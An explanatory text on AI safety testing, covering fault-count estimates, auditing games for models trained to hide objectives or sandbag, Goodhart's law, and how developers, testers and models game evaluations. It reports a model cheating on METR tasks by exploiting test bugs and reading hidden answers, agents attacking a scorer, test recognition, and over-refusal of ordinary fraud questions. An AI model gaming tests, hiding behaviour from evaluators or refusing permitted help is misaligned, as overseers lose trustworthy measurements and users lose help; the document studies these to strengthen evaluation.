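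The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the planted faults are easier, the testers look better than they are and the estimate is too low, while harder ones make it too high. Chance also makes the estimate imprecise. A team that finds seven of ten planted faults could have a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, which puts the total between 23 and 60.

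Capture-recapture avoids planting anything. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. For an AI system, two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 24 faults and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 40:

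estimated faults = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the teams found 32 different faults, so about eight remain.

This calculation assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is often false, because some faults are obvious to everyone. Suppose an assistant has 100 faults. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 80 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 26 faults, with 17 in common, which gives an estimate of about 40 faults in total. Together the teams would have found 35, so they would think they had found most of the faults when they had missed about two thirds.

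The estimate will instead be too high if the teams specialise. If one looks mainly at invoice fraud and the other at romance scams, they will find few faults in common. The estimate will also be too high if whoever compares the lists fails to notice that two differently worded reports describe the same fault. Obvious faults, which make the estimate too low, are probably the more common problem, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

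### Auditing games

Researchers have used a version of seeding, called an auditing game, to test whether people can discover a model's hidden behaviour. One group trains a model to have the behaviour, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

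That result shows that teams can find such an objective, but four teams are too few to say how often they will. Three successes out of four are compatible with a long-run rate from 19% to 99%. The outcome can also depend on how much access auditors have to the model. In another game from 2025, run by Taylor and colleagues, the models deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, which lets auditors send prompts and read replies but not look inside the model, was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

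Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a program as the auditor. They made versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses. A judging model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

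The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many opening texts for the model to continue. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings helped on some models but did worse overall.

The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on invented documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination (documents and the weaker method) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger method). On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A company that tested its auditors only on the easiest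 models would measure a success rate more than twice as high as if it had used only the hardest.

The scoring was generous because it did not penalize the auditor for nine wrong guesses out of ten. In a real audit, engineers would have to investigate all ten guesses. The results therefore measure sensitivity, the share of planted faults that testers find, but not the number of false alarms.

### When planted faults are unlike real ones

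Planting a behaviour in a model can make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have a false belief, a secret word or some other trait, and found that comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training can reveal what the training was about. A fault that developed gradually in ordinary training may not leave such a clear trace.

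Planting faults more realistically can make them harder to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 small models using seven training methods. Methods that mixed the planted behaviour into a model's normal training often made it harder to find with tools that read the model's internal activity. How easy the behaviour was to find still varied widely, even between models that showed it equally strongly.

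Careless planting can have the opposite effect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that another group had trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Some of these models had learned to give only the one-word answer, so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none. In a separate set of 19 models, one tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that auditors may sometimes fail because the planting has damaged the model.

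Wang and colleagues recommend three checks, which a commissioner could ask for before using a planted fault. The fault should appear when it is supposed to and not otherwise. The model should be about as capable as it was before the fault was planted. Its other answers and its internal activity should not reveal the fault.

Another option is to restore real faults by undoing old repairs in the copy. In the running example, last year's test produced 20 findings, and some could be reused if the new testers haven't seen them. These faults are realistic, but somebody has already found them, so a team's score on them will probably overstate its ability to find faults that everyone has missed.

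### A pass mark for the testers

With these precautions, the developer can set a success criterion for the search itself:

> The test team passes if it finds at least 18 of the 20 planted faults.

A team that finds 70% of such faults in the long run would pass only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence of a higher rate. But a team with a true rate of 90% would fail about a third of the time. Planting more faults would separate good teams from mediocre ones more reliably, but would leave less time to search for real faults.

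The developer should decide in advance what happens if the team finds too few of the planted faults. It can use the same rule as for a test that half the team missed through illness, where a fail still counts but a pass does not. The developer should also include some copies without planted faults, so that a team can't do well by reporting everything that looks odd.

The team's sensitivity is also one of the two rates in Kaur's formula for how much evidence an empty list provides. If the team finds a certain kind of serious fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing cuts the odds that such a fault exists to a tenth of what they were. If the planted faults were unusually easy to find and the team would find only half of the real ones, finding nothing only halves the odds.

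## How measures of safety work get gamed

A pass mark of 18 planted faults out of 20 gives testers a reason to get good at finding planted faults. If they notice that the developer always plants a fault by switching off a whole protection, they can pass by checking the protections one by one, without getting any better at finding weaknesses that nobody planted. Gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. A team may do this without bad faith, by repeating what worked last year.

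### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his remark that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This was the original form of Goodhart's law.

The social scientist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably had the idea before Goodhart.

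The most popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In Goodhart's version, if a developer rewards testers for the number of faults they report, that number stops being a good guide to how many faults there are. Campbell adds that the testing itself may get worse, because testers spend their time on whatever is rewarded. Strathern's version is the easiest to remember but is too strong, because a measure used as a target often gets worse only gradually.

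### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting the highest score also selects for measurement error that happened to raise it.

Suppose the developer trains 20 candidate versions of its chat assistant and plans to release the one whose safeguards score best:

score = true value + noise

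Let the true value and the noise be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.6. Its true value is lower:

expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

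Here the fraction is a half, so the winner's true value is about 1.3. The winner is still a good choice, since a version picked at random would average 0. The developer goes wrong only if it believes the score of 2.6. With 200 candidates, the winner would score about 3.9 and have a true value of about 1.9, so a wider search finds a better version but also exaggerates its quality more. According to *Embedded Agency*, this seems the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction (here, halving the score).

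Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the usual relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Among ordinary versions of the assistant, those that refuse more requests about fraud probably prevent more fraud. But if the developer keeps pushing refusals up, the assistant will eventually refuse to tell a pensioner whether an email is a scam, and further refusals may then create more victims. Measuring instruments can also fail at extremes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they can handle.

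In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what tied it to the goal. Suppose ten-page test reports have led to more repairs than short ones because careful testers write more. If the developer then requires ten pages, careless testers will write longer reports but won't test more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a program that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then makes them longer but no better.

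Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose goals differ from those of the people using a measure responds to it. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A company that pays outsiders for each jailbreak could have the same problem if one of its engineers left a weakness in place for a friend to report. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose, but suggested that later models might be able to.

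It is often hard to tell which variant is at work. A high score that drops on a retest could result from luck or from a developer tuning the system to the original questions. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing a variant from the symptom alone. The distinction matters because a larger test would average out luck but would not remove the effect of tuning.

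### When more optimisation does harm

Searching through more candidates still improved the result when the noise was normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that it can make the result worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose, for example, that one version in 500 triggers a bug in the judging program and gets a score that no other version can reach, whatever its real quality. If the developer picks the best of 20 versions, it has a 4% chance of picking one that triggered the bug. If it picks the best of 2,000, the chance is 98%, and a winner that triggered the bug is on average no safer than a version picked at random.

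El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the general case, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative. In that case, as selection gets stricter, the average quality of those selected rises at first, then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection.

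The reversal comes from a property of power laws. If the probability density of an error of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−*β*, an error known to exceed *x* exceeds it by *x*/(*β* − 2) on average. With *β* = 3.5, an error that must be at least 3 exceeds that minimum by an average of 2, and one that must be at least 6 exceeds it by an average of 4. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, so it tends to pass by more. Among the candidates that pass, the worst therefore tend to score highest.

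If true quality has a sufficiently thicker tail than the errors, the top scores are an excellent guide to quality. If the errors have the thicker tail, harm may still appear only under very strong selection. In one example where both followed power laws, harm began only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

For the less favourable cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a share √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the candidates, where *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal before selection. A correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting as few as the top 14%. Picking the best of 20, or the top 5%, would require a correlation of nearly 0.999. No safety test is likely to be that accurate, but the rule is far too strict if the errors are normally distributed.

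They also show that the damage has no limit if errors have the thickest tails where true quality is lowest, even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. This is a concern for safety testing because a model that deceives its testers may be both the worst candidate and the one with the most inflated score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose test underestimated how far users' tastes would follow what they had already seen. Across 100,000 settings, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the goal. Yet the setting with the best test score achieved only 986 on the goal, while another setting would have achieved over 56,000. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

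In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise. They argue this partly on the grounds that the harmful regime is plausibly the default, which is hard to assess without knowing the tails of the error distributions. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that a developer can't find the turning point by watching the score, because the score rises both before and after it.

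### Paying for the part that can be counted

Measures can contain errors, and rewarding people on a measure also changes how they work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 for jobs where the employer can measure only some of the tasks.

In a simplified version, a tester puts effort *x* into findings that the developer counts, and effort *y* into slow exploration that nobody can count. The tester earns a bonus *s* for each unit of *x* and gets satisfaction worth *m* from each unit of either. The effort costs the tester

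½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*

where *k*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the tasks compete. The higher it is, the more effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. The tester keeps adding effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

*x* + *ky* = *m* + *s*

*y* + *kx* = *m*

Solving the two equations gives

*x* = *m*/(1 + *k*) + *s*/(1 − *k*²)

*y* = *m*/(1 + *k*) − *ks*/(1 − *k*²)

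The bonus has a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, so it draws effort out of exploration whenever the tasks compete. Let a unit of counted work be worth *v* to the developer and a unit of exploration *w*. The bonus that maximises the joint benefit (the value of the work plus the tester's satisfaction, minus the cost of the effort) is then

*s* = *v* − *kw*

If the tasks don't compete, *k* is 0 and the developer should pay the full value of each finding. With *v* = 4 and *w* = 5, the best bonus is 1 when *k* is 0.6, and 0 when *k* is 0.8 or more.

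Suppose *k* is 0.6 and *m* is 8. Without a bonus, the tester puts 5 units into each task, for a joint benefit of 85. If the developer pays a bonus equal to the full value of 4, counted work rises to 11.25 units, exploration falls to 1.25, and the joint benefit falls to about 79. The best bonus raises the joint benefit only to about 86. So in this example, a developer that is unsure how strongly the tasks compete loses little by paying no bonus, but could lose a good deal by paying a large one.

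The conclusion reverses when tasks help each other (negative *k*). Keeping good records of each attempt probably makes exploration easier, so rewarding good records is safer than rewarding findings.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

The English health service ran something close to a large experiment on these incentives. From 2001, the government gave each health organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked being publicly shamed and fired. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

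One target required ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. In accurate records, the number of calls fell unevenly as response times got longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had changed the times of calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Faster driving would have shortened long and short journeys alike, without producing a spike at the limit.

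Services also had some freedom to decide which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules were unclear about when timing started.

Bevan and Hood describe three types of gaming, all familiar from Soviet factories. They count altered records as output distortion, but the table lists altered records separately because they leave different traces. The right-hand column applies each type to the chat assistant.

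| Type of gaming | In the health service | In a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect: people hold back because this year's result becomes next year's target | Researchers found it in cost targets in the 1990s | A team that could report 40 faults reports 25 and saves the rest |
| Threshold effect: people aim just to reach the target | Ambulance services aimed to meet the 75% target, not to exceed it | Engineers stop work on the safeguards once the best tester gets fewer than 25 requests fulfilled |
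| Output distortion: people neglect what the target leaves out | A hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years | Engineers repair the ten easiest faults and leave the serious ones |
| Altered records | Staff "corrected" ambulance times | A tester logs a 44-hour success as a 40-hour one, or the other way round |

The targets probably did some good as well. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. The share of patients who spent over four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though more people were using the departments.

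Those figures came from the organisations under pressure, so surveys of patients are more convincing. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they were, up from 69% two years earlier. If the surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, though the official figures understated their length. Government auditors also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

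Bevan and Hood don't know how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the data systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They also worry that honest managers will start gaming too once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. AI developers that compete on published safety scores could easily do the same.

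### The developer tunes to the test

A developer that knows which questions will be on a test can improve its score without making the system much safer. In the running example, engineers who have seen last year's 50 requests could write a filter that recognises those 50. Contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

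The clearest sign of gaming is a gap between results on known and new requests. Suppose the assistant blocks 49 of the 50 known requests but only 38 of 50 new ones on the same subjects. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but the new requests might be harder. Running both sets on a version from before the tuning would help settle that. If the older version blocks 35 of one set and 36 of the other, the sets are about equally difficult and the gap probably comes from tuning.

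Results that bunch near the limit are another sign of gaming. If the best tester gets 23 or 24 requests fulfilled in each of five successive releases, when 25 would mean a fail, somebody is probably adjusting the work to fit the limit. The engineers may only be stopping once they expect to pass, a threshold effect that the rules allow, but even then passing has become the goal.

High scores from many models on the same benchmark are weaker evidence of gaming, because the models may have either learned the test or become good at the task. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 could barely separate the leading models any more. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other articles can't tell whether a small improvement is just due to chance.

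Selection can inflate a developer's scores without any tuning. If a developer tests 20 versions and publishes only the best score, that score is too high for the regressional reason above, and it will tend to fall when someone repeats the test. Outsiders can't see this from the published score alone, so they need to know how many versions the developer tried.

### The testers improve their count

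Testers who earn money or prestige for each finding have a reason to report one weakness as several. If the same trick produces fake invoices from a bank, a landlord and a phone company, they can submit it three times.

Counting repairs reveals when testers have split one weakness into several findings. Suppose last year's 20 findings needed 16 separate repairs, while this year's 60 need 18. The number of findings has tripled, but the testers have found only two more distinct weaknesses than last year. This check works only if the engineers repair causes. If they block each reported message separately, even a badly split list of 60 findings will seem to need 60 repairs.

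Testers can also raise their count by choosing easy targets. In the logs, most attempts would go to a few of the 50 requests, and the average severity of findings would fall as their number rose. This pattern can also have an innocent explanation, since a real adversary who finds a weakness will keep exploiting it. The crowdworkers whom Feffer and colleagues described may just have been short of time. Avoiding difficult requests from the start is more suspicious, because the testers could not yet have learned where the safeguards are weak.

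A team that depends on the developer for its next contract may prefer to find too few faults. This is hard to spot, because a good system would also produce a short list of faults. Signs include severity ratings that drop between the draft and the final report, and faults that a second team finds quickly in areas the first team recorded as tested.

Readers need to know who could influence a report, even when no one has done so. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions because of their review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

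### The system exploits the scorer

That evaluation is also one of the best examples of a system gaming its test. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

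The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule for counting cheats has a drawback. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

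METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. That judgment is probably right, but it no longer depends on the test METR set out to run.

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also grew out of a test, this one of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The scorer is therefore a target too, and a commissioner who protects only the answer key may be protecting the wrong thing.

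A system may have exploited its scorer if its work passes the scorer but fails human inspection, if it finishes hard tasks implausibly fast, or if it gets a passing score on a task that has no solution. The score doesn't show any of these signs, so someone has to read the records.

### The system recognises the test

A system can also get a good safety score if it can recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves well only during them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol doing a substantial amount of reasoning about the evaluation environment. Such reasoning makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that a model would behave differently elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that it would.

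The effect on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the assistant would comply with 10% of fraud requests from real users, but refuses whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the test requests, and these are no different from the rest, then

measured compliance = (1 − *r*) × 10%

A model might behave well in every test it recognises and misbehave 10% of the time otherwise. The developer would then measure a misbehaviour rate of 8% if the model recognises a fifth of the tests, but only 1% if it recognises nine tenths. A new version that is only better at recognising tests will therefore look safer than the old one, although it behaves the same for real users.

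The main sign of evaluation awareness is that a system behaves better in obvious tests than in disguised ones, or when it has reason to think someone is watching. Researchers can also look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Ulurmak and Kurban want any claim about evaluation awareness to state the conditions, the denominator and the scoring procedure. A rate of 20% could be a share of all conversations or only of those in which the model misbehaved, and these would mean very different things.

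METR found it reassuring that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since more worrying tendencies would probably have been found too. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, and traditional pre-release testing does not provide that access.

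## Protecting a measure from being optimised against

A commissioner can't stop people from wanting a good score, but it can make most ways of gaming the measure harder or less rewarding, starting before anyone has a score to improve.

### Fixing the plan

The commissioner first writes down the success criterion and the planned analysis, dates the document and gives a copy to someone outside the project. The document specifies the exact version of the assistant, the counting rule, the number of attempts, the grounds for excluding an attempt, and any earlier versions the developer has already tested. Ulurmak and Kurban's research agenda includes two of these items, locked versions and a preset number of attempts.

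A fixed plan stops people from making choices after seeing the results. If a developer can pick from ten analyses, each with an independent 5% chance of passing a bad system, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass it.

Fixing a plan in advance also commits the evaluator to any flaws in it. The commissioner can allow departures from the plan if the report gives the planned result alongside the revised one. A plan offers no protection if someone has already run the test privately and written the plan to suit the result, which is one reason to keep the test material from the developer.

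### Holding requests back

A held-out test uses material kept from the people whose work it tests. Engineers who have never seen the 50 requests can't write a filter that recognises them. They still need requests to practise on, so the commissioner has to pay for two sets, written by the same people to the same instructions.

Test requests are hard to keep secret when the developer runs the system on its own computers, because its servers receive every request. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A company that serves its own model to the site can collect every prompt the model receives there. In the running example, the developer's logs could contain all 50 requests by the end of the first day. The commissioner can forbid the product team from reading the logs,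 but unless it can enforce the ban, it should treat the requests as used up after one test.

### How repeated use wears out a test

Even if nobody sees the requests, the scores reveal information about them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this and needs no skill. Suppose a test scores filters on which of 50 messages they block, where some messages are from fraudsters and some are harmless. Someone submits 100 filters that decide by tossing a coin, keeps those that were right more than half the time, and builds a new filter that follows their majority vote. The new filter will be right on about 80% of those 50 messages, but on only 50% of any others.

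Each filter scored slightly above chance on this test by luck, and the vote adds up those small advantages. On a test with 4,000 messages, the same 100 submissions would produce a score of only about 54%. The inflation grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the size of the test. Small tests therefore become unreliable after fewer submissions, and safety tests that need expert marking are usually small.

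Engineers can optimise against a measure without meaning to, by trying a change, keeping it if the score rises, and trying another. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who did this with random data. The analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 variables and a random label. Using both sets, the analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh data. The two scores agreed, which people often take as a sign that a result is real, only because the analyst had used the held-out data to choose the variables.

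### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout", a program that checks results against held-out data while revealing little of that data. The analyst works freely on the training data and asks the program whether a result, such as a filter's accuracy, also holds on the held-out set. If the two values are close, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added. It stops answering after it has done this a set number of times. In the simulation, a threshold of four percentage points was enough to prevent the false result.

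In theory, the program can answer an enormous number of questions, because those that reveal no overfitting use almost none of its budget. But the mathematical guarantee is no use for a test of 50 requests. The published formula requires about 14 million test items to answer 100 questions to within ten percentage points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's settings for direct use, and their own simulation used looser ones.

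Blum and Hardt's simpler method, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Each new best score is harder to beat than the last, so someone who submits random guesses sees very few new scores. In the version Blum and Hardt recommend for practical use, the margin is about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

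That margin also hides some real progress. If a change to a filter corrects five of the 50 decisions and spoils three, the net improvement is two. The margin would be nearly three, so the engineers would see their old score and might abandon a useful change.

Blum and Hardt reran a contest from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, using 1,785 real submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own rule, which rounded scores to five decimal places. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack, in which Kaggle's scores quickly became misleading while the Ladder's stayed close to true performance.

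The Ladder gives weaker protection if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with three product teams that each ask for scores effectively has three accounts.

Neither method is enough for the twelve-week test, because the testers give the engineers reports they can act on, and these reveal far more than a score does. The commissioner therefore can't fairly judge the repaired assistant on the same 50 requests and needs new ones.

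### How much tests are overfitted in practice

Old evidence from image recognition is fairly reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost a decade. They took images from the same sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

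Later models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if overfitting had caused the drop, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the ImageNet scores almost matched the originals.

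Blum and Hardt suggested that reuse sometimes does little damage because researchers who adopt a change only when it clearly beats the previous best in effect follow the same rule as the Ladder.

These results help a commissioner who wants to know which of two versions is better, but they are less reassuring for one who uses a fixed pass mark. The best ImageNet model scored 83% on the old images and 72% on the new ones, so even without any gaming it would have passed an 80% threshold on the old set and failed it on the new one.

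Recht and colleagues tested classifiers from published research. On Chatbot Arena, companies could test models privately and choose which to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4 in 2025. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is just noise. But a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. In an earlier reply, LMArena said that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this skipped the main problem, which was that companies could pick their best version and hide the other scores.

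The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a figure between these estimates. The intervals around the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good versions had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average, enough to overtake several rivals.

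Fresh votes after release would gradually remove that advantage, as LMArena says, but they would not correct for a model that suits the site's visitors better than it suits other people. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't represent the site's voters. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

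"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena plans to label its scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. A commissioner can copy the first proposal with almost no extra work by requiring the developer to list every version it tested, with its score.

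### Drawing new requests

The commissioner could have experts write a pool of 500 requests and draw 50 at random for each test. An engineer who knew the 50 from the last test would recognise only about five in the next. But after ten tests, about 65% of the pool would have appeared at least once, so the commissioner has to replace requests as it uses them.

Writing and checking 500 requests is expensive, and the random draw can change the verdict. If the best tester could get 40% of the pool fulfilled, a random sample of 50 would include 20 of those requests on average. But about 9% of samples would include 25 or more, and the safeguards would then fail the test. Drawing a fixed number from each type of fraud and each level of difficulty reduces this variation.

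Engineers could still tune the assistant to the whole pool of test requests if it leaked. A leak matters less the larger and more varied the pool is, because an assistant that withstands 500 very different requests probably has good safeguards. If the pool is narrow, engineers could tune the assistant to the patterns those requests share.

### Separate pass marks and separate people

A developer can hide a weakness by averaging it with a strength. Suppose one assistant blocks 98% of fraud requests but also refuses 40% of ordinary ones, while another blocks 80% and refuses 22%. If the score is the average of the fraud requests blocked and the ordinary requests answered, both assistants get 79%. With separate pass marks, such as blocking at least 95% and refusing at most 5%, both would fail, and the results would show where each needs work. Similarly, Ulurmak and Kurban want evidence about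 a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness reported separately instead of in a single safety score.

Requiring a system to pass more measures makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If five independent measures each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good system, it will fail at least one about 23% of the time. Separate measures also give less protection than they seem to if they share a weakness. For example, if the same lenient judge marks everything, one trick can raise every score.

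The commissioner should also divide the work, so that one group writes the requests and the marking guide, another runs the test, and a third marks the replies without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. Anyone who wants to change the result then needs an accomplice. The markers can't casually ask a tester what a reply was supposed to achieve, which makes misunderstandings more likely, so they should practise on old replies first. Given the Hugging Face attack, the commissioner should make sure that the system under test can't reach the scoring program.

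### Random audits

Reading every record would be expensive, but a random sample can be enough to deter gaming. A simple calculation shows how large it has to be. Suppose a tester gains 10 by falsifying a record and loses 50 if caught. If *a* is the share of records audited and *d* the probability that an audit detects the falsification, cheating doesn't pay when

*a* × *d* × 50 > 10, so *a* × *d* > 0.2

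If audits detect 70% of falsified records, the commissioner has to audit more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the findings, which means checking 12 out of 40. The commissioner should choose these at random after the testers have filed their reports, because a tester who knows which records an auditor will read can falsify the others.

A commissioner can audit fewer records if one detected falsification triggers a review of all that tester's work. Suppose a tester gains 100 by falsifying ten records, 10% of records are audited, and an audit detects a falsified record 70% of the time. The chance of catching at least one is about 52%. If that triggers a full review with the same detection rate, and the penalty is 50 for each falsified record found, the expected penalty is about 186. This would deter regular cheating but not a single falsification, for which the expected penalty is only 3.5.

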